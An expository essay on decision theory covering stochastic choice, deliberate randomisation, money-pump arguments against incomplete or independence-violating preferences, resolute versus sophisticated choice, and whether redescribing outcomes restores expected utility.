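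Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, express the general limit in terms of bets. Suppose three tickets each pay $1, one if the agent chooses A over B, one if it chooses B over C, and one if it chooses C over A. With the frequencies in Si's example as prices, the three tickets cost $2.20 together, but they pay at most $2 under any consistent way of choosing, so someone who buys all three is certain to lose money. They prove that choice frequencies come from a random mixture of consistent choice rules exactly when no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The loss falls on someone who bets on the agent's choices, not on the agent.

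### What choice frequencies reveal

If an agent draws a new utility function at each choice, an observer cannot always work out how likely each function is from choices among sure outcomes. Suppose an agent has two equally likely rankings of four options, A > B > C > D and B > A > D > C. Swapping C and D in each ranking gives A > B > D > C and B > A > C > D, again equally likely. Both pairs produce the same choice frequencies on every menu, because the order of C and D matters only when neither A nor B is available. The observer therefore cannot tell from these frequencies whether the agent prefers C to D when it prefers A to B. The economist Peter Fishburn published an example of this kind in 1998.

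Choices between lotteries can reveal the distribution of the agent's random utilities if every draw is a vNM utility function. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, and set the utilities of $0 and $100 to 0 and 1 on every draw. The agent then chooses a 60% chance of $100 over a certain $50 whenever the utility of $50 is below 0.6. If it does so in 30% of its choices, the utility of $50 is below 0.6 on 30% of the draws. Repeating this with other chances of $100 gives the whole distribution of the utility of $50.

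Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, gives a short proof for any finite number of money prizes. Lin compares a lottery that gives every prize some chance with slightly altered versions of itself. How often the agent prefers the original shows how often a certain weighted sum of the utilities is below a certain number. Different alterations give the distribution of every such sum, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

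This comparison works for expected utility because each function trades off the chances of different prizes at the same rates everywhere. If the rates can vary from one lottery to another, an observer may learn how often each rate occurs at each lottery without learning which rates at different lotteries occur together. Lin shows that the observer can still recover the distribution if the agent gives extra weight to disappointing results, as in Gul's 1991 model. Under weighted utility theory, a special case of the SSB model, the observer can recover it with three prizes but not always with four or more. So even a small departure from expected utility can make it impossible to identify an agent's random tastes from its choices.

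The common-scale problem remains even when the observer can recover the distribution. Setting the worst prize to 0 and the best to 1 on every draw is only a convention. Ahn and Sarver point out that we can rescale each utility function separately without changing any choice. So the observer cannot tell from the choice frequencies whether replacing one option with another would make the agent better off on average.

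These methods also assume that choosing reveals the agent's tastes without changing them. In Pramanik's model, other people's inferences about tastes affect how those tastes develop. For example, investors who see heavy trading in a risky asset may come to want more of it. Pramanik proves that some of the resulting choice patterns cannot come from tastes that change independently of what people do.

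### Randomising on purpose

People sometimes give different answers when they know they are being asked the same question again, so the variation may be intentional. The economist Mark Machina pointed out in 1985 that an agent has a reason to randomise if it prefers a mixture of two options to each of them. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, develop this idea into a general model. The agent has a fixed ranking of lotteries and chooses the best lottery it can create by randomising among the options on a menu. It does not enjoy randomising for its own sake.

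An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers to randomise, but Garrabrant's rule of multiplying two expected utilities gives an agent a reason to. Another reason is being unsure which utility function to use. In the cautious rule that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe, the agent has a set W of utility functions for money. For each function, it finds the lottery's certainty equivalent, meaning the certain sum that the function ranks equal to the lottery. It then values the lottery at the lowest of these sums:

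V(X) = min v⁻¹(E_X[v]), over all v in W.

Here E_X[v] is the expected utility of lottery X according to v, and v⁻¹ converts that utility back into money. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the certainty equivalent, so this rule doesn't require a common scale.

Suppose someone needs to buy a ticket tomorrow but does not know whether it will cost $50 or $100. For the $50 ticket, their utility function gives 0 to $0, 0.1 to $40, 0.9 to $50 and 1 to $100. For the $100 ticket, it gives 0 to $0, 0.1 to $90 and 1 to $100. Both functions are straight lines between these points. The person can take one of two bets, or toss a coin to decide between them:

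| | Worth if the ticket costs $50 | Worth if it costs $100 | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $50 | $47.75 | $40 | $40 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $45 | $94.44 | $45 |
| Coin toss between the two bets | $46.38 | $91.91 | $46.38 |

For example, on the first utility function, the bet on $100 has an expected utility of 0.5, the same as a certain $45. The cautious agent prefers this bet to the bet on $50, so by independence, it should also prefer it to a coin toss between the two bets. But the agent prefers the coin toss to either bet, because compared with the $100 bet, the toss has a higher expected utility on the first function and only a slightly lower one on the second.

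The same rule can explain the preferences in the Allais lotteries. A guaranteed $1 million is worth $1 million under every utility function, so caution does not lower its value. The agent values a risky lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that, when the set of functions is finite, a cautious agent strictly prefers to randomise in some choices if and only if it has this bias towards certainty.

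An observer can test whether someone is randomising deliberately or has random utility. Apart from ties, someone who draws a vNM utility function never chooses the coin toss from a menu that also contains both bets, but the cautious agent would gladly choose it. The cautious agent can also violate regularity. Suppose we add a certain $47 to the menu of two bets. The best mixture takes the bet on $50 about 98% of the time and the bet on $100 the other 2%. It is worth about $47.70, so the agent chooses it over the certain $47. The small chance of the $100 bet makes the mixture acceptable on the second function.

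If we remove the $100 bet, any chance of the $50 bet lowers the value on the second function below $47, so the agent takes the $47 for certain. Removing the $100 bet has therefore lowered the probability of choosing the $50 bet from 98% to zero, which cannot happen if the agent chooses by drawing a utility function. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent whose ranking of lotteries is continuous must violate regularity in some choices if it ever randomises for a reason other than breaking ties.

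They argue that such violations need not be mistakes, because the agent has a stable ranking and chooses the best available mixture. This defends the agent's consistency but doesn't justify its caution, since the rule ignores how likely each utility function is. Someone who is 99% sure that the ticket will cost $100 would still take the bet on $50 about 98% of the time, although that bet will almost certainly be of little use. If the agent can put both functions on a common scale and give them probabilities, averaging them makes better use of what it knows. The cautious rule is easier to defend when the agent can do neither.

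Even then, like the doctor with one kidney, the agent benefits from tossing a coin only if it accepts the result. But if it gets the bet on $50, it would rather toss again.

Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give a test for whether an agent's known preferences are compatible with a liking for mixtures. In the simplest contradiction, the agent ranks a mixture below every lottery in it, whereas a cautious agent never considers a mixture worse than its worst part. The test also finds contradictions that appear only when several comparisons are combined, and it remains practical with many comparisons.

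## Whether such agents can be led into a sure loss

Several of the agents described so far make a plan and later want to depart from it. The doctor wants to toss the coin again, and the job candidate cannot count on refusing the dean's later offers. An exploiter who knows this can take money from the agent, as the dean did with the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson has similar schemes for agents with preferential gaps and for agents who violate independence. The scheme for gaps needs a premise that the dean's did not, and both schemes fail against an agent that takes the past into account when it chooses.

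### Two swaps that permit a loss

Suppose someone owns a Fabergé egg and has a preferential gap between it and a wedding album, so they have no preference between the two, even if either came with a few dollars less. The simplest scheme in *Money-Pump Arguments* starts with an offer to swap the egg for the album. If the owner accepts, the exploiter offers to swap the egg back for the album plus $1. Neither swap gives the owner something they rank below what they hold, so they may accept both. They would then have the egg and $1 less than if they had kept it.

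This is the Single-Souring Money Pump. The owner may end up with a loss but is not forced into one, because they may just as well keep the album. If they keep it, the exploiter has traded an album for an egg and made no profit.

Gustafsson nevertheless asks where an owner who accepts both swaps goes wrong, and argues that the mistake is the first swap:

1. Accepting both swaps is irrational, because the owner knowingly pays for what they could have kept for free.
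2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational. By then only the album and the egg less $1 are left, and the owner ranks neither below the other. This step uses decision-tree separability, the principle that only what can still happen matters.
4. The first swap is therefore irrational. Since its rationality cannot depend on what the owner will in fact do later, it is irrational even if they go on to keep the album.

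The argument supports a precaution principle. An agent should not pass up an option if it might then permissibly end up with something it ranks lower and could not end up with anything it ranks higher. An owner who follows this principle keeps the egg, so the two-swap scheme fails.

### Four offers that force one

The Precaution Money Pump turns this caution against the owner. They again hold the egg and know the whole series of offers. The exploiter first offers to end the dealings for $1, and then for $2. The third offer is to swap the egg for the album, and the fourth is the same swap for an extra $1. Accepting any offer ends the dealings, and an owner who refuses all four keeps the egg for free. Backward induction runs from the last offer to the first:

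| Offer | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | The owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Album less $1 | Egg | Either, since there is a gap |
| Third | Album | Egg, or album less $1 | Accept, by the precaution principle |
| Second | Egg less $2 | Album | Either, since there is a gap |
| First | Egg less $1 | Album, or egg less $2 | Accept, by the precaution principle |

The owner pays $1 to keep their own egg because they might otherwise pay $2 at the second offer. They might pay the $2 because the only alternative they foresee is ending up with the album. They foresee that outcome because, at the third offer, they would be afraid of later paying $1 for the album.

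The scheme works only if the gap remains when a small cost is added to either option. Gustafsson defends this assumption by saying that perplexity about how to compare two things should be symmetrical. If the gap also remains with larger differences in money, a longer series of offers can make the first payment very large.

Unlike the dean's scheme, this one has a recommended choice that does not end the dealings, since the owner may refuse the second offer. Gustafsson therefore gives a separate proof that does not rely on how the owner would behave after an irrational choice. If a rational owner could reach the fourth offer, they might choose either way there, so the precaution principle would have forbidden them to refuse the third. If they could reach the third offer but not the fourth, they would take the album at the third. In that case they might choose either way at the second offer,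 so the principle would have forbidden them to refuse the first. If they could reach only the second offer, they would have to pay $2 there, and paying $1 at the start would have been better.

The outcome depends on the precaution principle at the first and third offers. An owner who judged each offer by itself would refuse the first two, because they would rather have the egg than have the egg and less money.

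The principle is hardest to accept when the owner knows how they will break a tie. Suppose they know they will always keep what they hold unless they prefer the alternative. They could then safely take the album in the two-swap scheme, but the principle forbids it. Gustafsson replies that the argument for the principle doesn't depend on what the owner expects to do, so it applies even when they are certain how they will choose.

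This reply is not fully convincing. If an owner who was sure of keeping the album then paid $1 for the egg, the loss might come from their mistaken prediction and not from the first swap. Gustafsson does not blame a job candidate who loses money because the dean knew more than they did, and an owner who mispredicts their own choice seems to have a similar excuse.

### Remembering what one turned down

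In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that agents with gaps in their preferences never choose an option they rank below one they have already turned down. In the two-swap scheme, an owner who follows this policy and has swapped the egg for the album will not then accept the egg less $1, because they rank it below the egg they gave up.

The policy also works against the four offers. By the fourth offer, the owner has turned down the album, so the policy forbids taking the album less $1 and they must keep the egg. They know this at the third offer, so they can safely take the album or refuse it. At the second offer, they have turned down the egg less $1, so they cannot take the egg less $2. So if they refuse the first offer, they end up with the egg or the album and pay no fee. The policy does not forbid paying $1 at the first offer, since the owner has turned nothing down yet.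 But they no longer have any reason to pay, because they can plan to keep the egg for free and rely on never paying more for it.

Thornley also showed that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. An agent with foresight passes up A for a choice between B and C only if at least one of them is not worse than A. Now suppose the agent prefers B to C, but the policy rules out B because it is worse than A, leaving the agent with C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so the agent would not have passed up A.

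This proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and that it knows in advance what offers it will get. Without that knowledge the policy can fail. Suppose the owner takes the album and then unexpectedly has to give it up for either the egg less $1 or the egg less $2. The owner ranks both below the egg they turned down, so the policy forbids both. But the loss comes from the surprise, not from the gap in the owner's preferences.

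The policy violates decision-tree separability. Someone who simply came across a choice between the egg and the album less $1 could take either. The owner at the fourth offer has the same two options but must keep the egg, because they turned down the album earlier.

### A general result for incomplete preferences

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once described an agent that has either a mushroom or an anchovy pizza and never trades it for the other. He thought that nothing need be wrong with such an agent. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell retract that view and argue that incomplete preferences lead an agent to a dominated strategy, one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another it could have followed.

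Petersen replies with a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The theorems build on a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under this rule, an agent first eliminates every option it ranks below another, and then any remaining option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen applies the rule to whole plans and adds a way to break ties. If several plans are acceptable now, the agent may not pick one that was worse than another of them at an earlier point.

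Petersen shows that, with this addition, an agent never ends up with a worse result than another it could have planned for. The theorem therefore rules out both forced losses and permitted ones, like the loss in the two-swap scheme. It covers agents that choose the best plan afresh at each step and agents that predict their later choices by backward induction. It also allows for chance events along the way, but for agents that plan afresh, the probability of an event must not depend on what they plan to do after it. Bradley's rule alone does not protect agents that use backward induction.

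The agent's preferences need only be Suzumura consistent, which means that no cycle of "at least as preferred as" contains a strict preference. They do not have to be transitive, so someone could prefer A to B and B to C while having a preferential gap between A and C.

This theorem is consistent with Gustafsson's proof, which derives the precaution principle from decision-tree separability. Petersen's tie-breaking rule violates separability because it depends on the past.

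### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had two objections to Thornley's argument. The first was that an agent that cannot compare two goods will not mind swapping them in either direction, so an exploiter can choose whichever swap helps to complete a money pump. But an agent with no preference between two goods can still refuse a swap that would complete a loss, and it can use Thornley's policy to identify those swaps.

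Yudkowsky also pointed out that a rock can never lose by its own standards, because it wants nothing. He asked for an example of an agent that steers the future effectively, does not maximise expected utility and still never gives up free money. He cited the complete class theorem, by which a policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. Thornley replied that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent with gaps in its preferences will follow a dominated policy. He added that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete.

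The owner of the egg is a better example than the rock. They always take more money when nothing else is at stake, and they would happily swap the egg for the album and $10,000. They might refuse the album and $1, but to get that dollar they would have to give up the egg. Yet no single utility function represents their preferences, since adding a dollar to either the egg or the album does not make them prefer it to the other. They have goals and act on them, and with Petersen's rule they never follow a plan that is worse than another by their own ranking.

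### Paying to prevent one's own choice

Agents who violate independence face a simpler scheme, which does not need the precaution principle. Take an agent that follows Buchak's theory with the risk function r(p) = p², and gives utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to $0, $1 million and $5 million. Suppose that its utility rises evenly between $0 and $1 million. This agent has two preferences that conflict with independence:

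- It prefers a ten in eleven chance of $5 million to a certain $1 million, because (10/11)² × 2 is about 1.65 and the certain million is worth 1.
- It prefers a certain $1 million to the Allais lottery L3, which gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. L3 is worth 0.9901.

The agent has a guaranteed $1 million. An exploiter announces that they will draw one of 100 tickets. If they draw one of tickets 1 to 11, they will offer to swap the million for a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. If they draw any of the other 89, nothing happens. Before the draw, they offer to cancel it for $5,000.

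The agent knows that it would accept the swap, so refusing to pay would leave it with L3, worth 0.9901. Paying leaves it with $995,000 for certain, worth 0.995, so it pays. Whichever ticket comes up, it is $5,000 poorer than if it had refused both offers and kept the full million.

This is the Independence Money Pump. It works against any agent that prefers A to B on their own but reverses that preference when each is mixed with the same C, and it does not assume completeness or transitivity. It does not work directly against an agent that becomes indifferent when the options are mixed. For such an agent, *Money-Pump Arguments* replaces A with a slightly worse version that the agent still prefers to B. If the agent's preferences are transitive, the mixture with this worse A should then rank below the mixture with B, which reverses the preference.

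Another scheme works against anyone with the Allais preferences, however they compare $1 million with the ten in eleven chance. Suppose a coin toss will give them L2 on heads and L3 on tails. After the toss, they would pay $2 to swap L2 for L1, or L3 for L4. But a toss between L1 and L4 gives the same overall chances as a toss between L2 and L3: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. They would pay $2 whichever way the coin landed, with no change in their overall chances, so before the toss they would rather pay the exploiter $1 not to offer the swaps.

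### Hammond's two conditions

Hammond's theorem explains why an agent that violates independence can be led into a sure loss. It shows that an agent must satisfy independence if it follows through on its plans and, at each choice, considers only what can still happen.

For example, if the drinker who prefers tea to coffee considers only what can still happen, they will choose tea on heads, whatever they would have had on tails. If they also follow through on their plans, they must have planned before the toss to choose tea on heads, as independence requires.

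Expected utility maximisers meet both conditions because the expected utility of a plan is a sum over its branches, each weighted by its probability. So the best choice within each branch is also part of the best plan.

An agent that violates independence must give up one of the two conditions, but the theorem does not prove that it needs both to avoid exploitation. It can give up the first by accepting that it will depart from its favourite plan and planning for this in advance, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. Or it can give up the second and stick to the plan.

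### Why foresight is not enough

Sophisticated choosers can avoid some money pumps but not all. In *On The Independence Axiom*, Kendiukhov describes a scheme in which an agent pays before a coin toss to replace one plan with another, then pays again after the toss to switch back. A sophisticated chooser foresees the second payment, so it does not make the first. Kendiukhov first claimed that such choosers are immune to money pumps, but in the Independence Money Pump the agent pays at the start because it foresees what it will do later. Thornley pointed this out in a comment, and Kendiukhov accepted that sophisticated choosers are exploitable in a way that resolute ones are not.

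An agent can also lose money through foresight when nobody is trying to exploit it. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example with the urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown odds and would give up a couple of dollars to avoid them. With $1 as the unit, it has two options:

- *Fixed bet*: it gets $1, plus $100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
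- *Flexible bet*: it sees the coin first. On heads, it can bet $100 on red, or take $2 and bet $100 on black. On tails, it can bet $100 on red, or take $2 and bet $100 on yellow.

If the agent takes the flexible bet and chooses black on heads and yellow on tails, it wins the $100 in the same cases as with the fixed bet and gets $1 more. Before the coin is tossed, this plan has a one third chance of winning, whatever the mix of balls. Once the coin has landed, the chance depends on the unknown mix, so the agent would switch to red, which it knows has a one third chance. Because it foresees this switch, it values the flexible bet as a one third chance of $100. It therefore takes the fixed bet, which gives the same chance plus a dollar. In doing so, it gives up the extra dollar it would certainly have gained by taking the flexible bet and keeping to the plan.

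### Sticking to the plan

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice as a way to avoid a sure loss. A resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start. In Jaffray's example, it takes the flexible bet and bets on black when the coin lands heads. A resolute owner of the certain million refuses to pay the $5,000 and later refuses the swap.

The right bet after heads can now depend on what the agent would have had if the coin had landed tails. Jaffray changes the example so that the unknown-odds bet is on black after either result, and the fixed bet pays nothing. The coin no longer balances black against yellow, so the agent's best plan is to bet on red whichever way the coin lands. After heads, it has the same two bets to choose from as before, but it should now choose red.

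Planning is also harder without separability. An agent that looks only forward can settle each choice in turn, working back from the end. With five coin tosses, each followed by a yes or no choice, it has to settle 682 choices. A resolute agent that compared every complete plan would have to compare 2⁶² plans, which is more than four billion billion.

Jaffray therefore looks for weaker commitments. In one, each later self may freely choose any step that belongs to at least one undominated plan. This stops an agent from paying to return to an earlier position or to avoid information. But the agent can still combine steps from different undominated plans into a dominated one. To prevent this, later selves must also choose continuations that belong to the same undominated plan as the steps already taken.

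Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice is a dilemma. Suppose the owner of the million sees ticket 7 come up and gets the offer to swap. If they still prefer the ten in eleven chance, refusing it means acting against their all-things-considered preference. The plan was a means to what they wanted at the start, and it no longer gets them what they want. If the plan has changed their preferences so that they now want to keep the million, they avoid the loss only by giving up the preferences that exposed them to it.

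Being able to change one's preferences, or to make oneself unable to depart from a plan, also adds an option at the start. Gustafsson argues that taking this option may have a cost. If it costs the owner more than $5,000, they would rather pay the exploiter.

Kendiukhov replies that a resolute agent need not do either. Its preferences may concern the whole course of events, and those preferences do not change when ticket 7 comes up. The dilemma assumes that an agent's real preferences at a choice point are the ones it would have if it considered only what can still happen.

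This reply makes resolute agents consistent, but it also makes clear what they are committed to. On ticket 7, the owner keeps the million because this fits well with what they would have had on tickets 12 to 100, even though those tickets can no longer come up.

The dilemma is much weaker against agents with gaps in their preferences. At the fourth offer, the owner of the egg has no preference between the egg and the album less $1, so keeping the egg neither goes against their preferences nor changes them. Gustafsson separately objects to requiring people to follow a plan whenever they do not prefer to depart from it. The owner avoided planning for the album less $1 because the album was available without the fee. At the fourth offer it no longer is, so that reason no longer applies and, on Gustafsson's argument, paying would not be irrational.

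Gustafsson may be right that paying would not be irrational at that point, but neither would keeping the egg. Since the owner has to choose somehow, they can make a habit of choosing in the way that never costs them anything. The exploiter can profit only if the owner can't rely on this habit, and the objection gives no reason to think they can't.

### Whether the past can be a reason

The remaining disagreement is over whether past choices, or events that did not happen, can affect what is rational now. Gustafsson treats a lost opportunity as a sunk cost. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects decision-tree separability on the grounds that someone who chooses in one branch also chooses for their counterparts in others. It argues that agents need to think this way to succeed in some decision problems.

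In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $100 after a coin has landed tails, and whether paying counts as success depends on when one measures it. A policy of paying is better on average before the toss, but worse once the coin has landed tails. Similarly, in the Independence Money Pump, the resolute agent does better by the standards it had at the start, while the forward-looking agent does better by the standards it has at each choice. Money pump arguments use only the standards at the start, so they cannot show which standard is correct.

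Petersen's theorem mostly settles the question for preferences with gaps, because it means that no series of offers known in advance will lead an agent that follows the rule into a loss. A defender of completeness would therefore have to show that it is irrational to let the past break a tie. The comparison with sunk costs does not show this, since the owner who keeps the egg is not doing something they would rather not do, unlike someone who sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket.

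Agents who violate independence need more than a tie-breaker, because possibilities that are no longer open must affect their choices. The best evidence that this is reasonable would be a case where unrealised possibilities clearly matter and nothing that actually happened explains why. The doctor's coin toss falls just short of this. Many people think that Ben's lost chance is a reason not to toss again, but this could be explained by a fact about the actual world, namely that he had a fair chance.

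Resolute and updateless agents, however, would face a serious objection if they had no principled way to choose the point from which they plan. An agent that plans from before a coin toss could also plan from before it learned that there would be a toss, or from before it knew anything at all. Different starting points can lead to different plans, as they do when the agent has to guess how likely it once was to meet Omega or No-mega. A forward-looking agent does not have this problem, because it always plans from its current situation.

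## Whether describing outcomes more finely restores expected utility

A defender of expected utility can agree that the doctor should toss a coin and still deny that this violates independence. The description of an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, and "Ann gets the kidney" leaves out whether Ben had a chance. If other apparent violations also come from incomplete descriptions, fuller descriptions might remove them.

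### Three violations redescribed

The usual description of the Allais lotteries leaves out regret. An agent who wins nothing with L3 regrets having turned down a certain million, which makes that outcome worse than winning nothing with L1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once regret is included, L1 and L3 have different prizes on ticket 1, so independence no longer connects the two choices.

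The strength of regret needed depends on the other utilities. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2. L1 then has an expected utility of 0.12 and L2 has 0.11. Without regret, L3 has an expected utility of 1.01 and L4 has 1, so regret must lower the utility of winning nothing by more than 1 to make L4 better. If $5 million has a utility of 2 instead, regret must lower the utility of winning nothing by more than 9, which is nine times the utility of $1 million. Regret is therefore a less plausible explanation of a preference for L4 in people who value the larger prize much more.

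In the doctor's case, suppose giving either patient the kidney has a utility of 1 if the other had a fair chance of getting it and 0.8 if not. Tossing a coin then has an expected utility of 1, while giving the kidney to Ann without a toss has 0.8. Once Ann has won a fair toss, giving her the kidney has a utility of 1, so the doctor has no reason to toss again.

Cyclic preferences can disappear in the same way. Maurice, for example, thinks staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) gives the transitive ranking that results when his two ways of staying at home count as different outcomes. From best to worst, it is: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

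A reader of Garrabrant's essay similarly suggested letting the married couple's utility for each city depend on whether Bob gets the job offer. Atlanta can then be better than Boston if he doesn't get it. The reader thought it more natural for the couple to care about events than to have preferences that change with the probabilities.

But the couple's preferences do change with the probabilities. With the made-up utilities above, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of an offer is above one third. At 20%, the plan with Atlanta scores 2.8 × 2.8 = 7.84, and the plan with Boston scores 2 × 4.4 = 8.8. If no offer comes, the event is the same whether the chance of an offer was 20% or 80%, yet the couple choose different cities in the two cases. To restore independence, the outcome must also include how good Bob's chances were.

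### Preferences over what would have happened

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, develop a general version of this approach. A counterfactual utility function assigns a number to each combination of the action taken and the results of every available action, including those the agent doesn't take. For example, a doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to withhold the drug from a patient it would have saved.

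Koch and colleagues apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to these longer outcomes. An agent's preferences over lotteries on them satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent maximises expected counterfactual utility.

They test this on another version of the Allais choices. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option, so these preferences violate independence if only money matters. To add regret, Koch and colleagues use a formula that David Bell proposed in 1982. If someone gets y dollars when the other option would have paid z, their utility is

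y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)).

The number λ determines how strongly they feel regret. If λ is 0.003 and the two lotteries are independent, the expected utilities are:

| Choice | Chance of $4,000 | Chance of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% against 100% | 1,580 | 2,985 |
| 20% against 25% | −820 | −23,664 |

The agent makes the same choices as most people but satisfies independence. The outcomes now include which option the agent chose and what the other option would have paid, so the 75% chance of nothing is no longer the same in both options.

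However, the regret in this example is extreme. Missing out on $3,000 is as bad as losing about $8,100, and missing out on $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. Even with λ at 0.0024, close to the lowest value that works, the figures are about $1,300 and $14,800. The formula shows that regret could lead to these choices, but it is not a convincing account of how most people feel.

The axioms also hold only for the longer outcomes. If we consider only what the agent actually receives, its preferences still violate independence and may violate transitivity. Koch and colleagues identify the extra axiom that would restore an ordinary utility function, which requires the agent to be indifferent to what would have happened under other actions. Someone who explains the Allais choices by regret rejects this axiom but can accept the other four.

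### When any behaviour fits

If we can add any detail to an outcome, almost any rule for choosing becomes a case of maximising expected utility. Suppose a rule gives each lottery X a value V(X). We can describe each prize as "this prize, won in lottery X" and give it a utility of V(X). All the prizes in X then have the same utility, so the expected utility of X is also V(X). On Buchak's theory, Bob values a coin toss for $100 at $25. Under these descriptions, winning $100 in that toss and winning nothing both have a utility of 25.

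*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) also uses redescription to represent anyone who follows Buchak's theory as ranking options by their expected value. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak denies that expected utility theory can capture these people's preferences.

Including the menu in each outcome removes cycles just as easily. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but takes the smallest if the largest is missing. No single ranking of the slices fits both choices. If each outcome also includes what is left for the others, the two menus have no options in common, so the guest cannot be inconsistent. Baccelli and Mongin consider this defence trivial.

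They also argue that redescribing the Allais outcomes using existing theories of regret or disappointment either saves the axiom or reproduces the choices, but not both. Koch and colleagues do both only by applying the axiom to different lotteries.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory and sees nothing wrong with this. However an agent behaves, its only goal might be to behave that way, and the behaviour would then serve its goal. Schwarz wants a theory of how to pursue any goals with the information one has. Economists who want to predict what people buy need a narrower theory, in which utility depends on material goods.

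Schwarz's position is consistent, but it makes the claim that rational agents maximise expected utility much less interesting. If every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, the claim rules out no behaviour and so predicts none. To predict or criticise an agent's choices, we also need to know something about its values.

### Lotteries nobody could offer

More detailed outcomes also cause a problem for the theorem, which requires preferences over every possible lottery on the outcomes. If "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" is an outcome, one of those lotteries gives it with certainty. But if Ann is certain to win the toss, the toss isn't fair. To measure the outcome's utility as we did for Bangkok, the doctor would have to compare this impossible lottery with others. Maurice would have to compare mountaineering with "staying at home when Rome is the only alternative".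 He could never face that choice, because mountaineering would be an alternative too.

Koch and colleagues' theorem also requires preferences over policies that nobody could carry out. Some of these policies would assign each patient a treatment based on what would happen to them under every treatment, although a doctor can observe the result of only one.

Savage's theory has the same problem, because it treats every assignment of outcomes to states of the world as an option. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone likes lemonade more in hot weather, so the weather must be part of the outcome. The theory must then include an option that gives them "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day.

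The philosopher James Dreier thinks preferences about such impossible options are less of a problem than they seem. Others have tried to do without these options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu proved essentially Savage's result while assuming only two options that each give the same outcome in every state.

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids the problem by ranking only propositions that the agent thinks might be true. A proposition's desirability is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) extends this theory to propositions about what would have happened. Suppose the coin lands heads and Ben gets the kidney. The doctor thinks this is better if Ann would have got it on tails than if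 Ben would have got it either way.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that both the doctor's preferences and the Allais preferences can maximise desirability in this sense. They don't call this maximising expected utility, because they use that term only for theories that evaluate each possible result separately from the others. They therefore conclude that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, even though their own theory still uses a probability-weighted average. But in Jeffrey's theory, an agent's preferences don't always determine its beliefs. The same preferences may fit two probability functions that differ on which of two events is more likely.

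### Which differences may count

John Broome argued that if outcomes could be redescribed without limit, no preferences would violate transitivity. Mamou describes two limits that Broome proposed. One is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction between outcomes but hold that rationality sometimes requires indifference between them.

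Suppose Maurice has no good reason to care what the alternative to staying at home was. Under the first limit, the two ways of staying at home are a single outcome, so his preferences are cyclic again. Under the second, they are different outcomes, but he must be indifferent between them. Given his other preferences, transitivity requires him to prefer one to the other, so he still violates it.

*Money-Pump Arguments* treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, a rule close to Broome's first one. Gustafsson thinks Maurice may care about being a coward, though not about the list of alternatives as such. The relevant outcome is then "at home without being a coward", and Maurice could face a choice between that and mountaineering. If he would still choose mountaineering, his preferences form a real cycle and the Upfront Money Pump can exploit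 him.

The same rule helps Gustafsson defend the money pumps. The dean's job candidate might prefer B to the outcome "A−, when I could have kept A for free" and so refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about being exploited for its own sake. At the first offer, the candidate can already predict that they won't keep A, so they should regard it as lost. Gustafsson acknowledges that such limits on what people may prefer go beyond a purely formal decision theory.

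Whether an agent has violated an axiom depends on the limits we set on how finely outcomes may be described. If people may care about having turned down a certain million, an Allais chooser who would regret doing so satisfies independence. Otherwise, they violate it. Whether people may care about this doesn't follow from the axioms.

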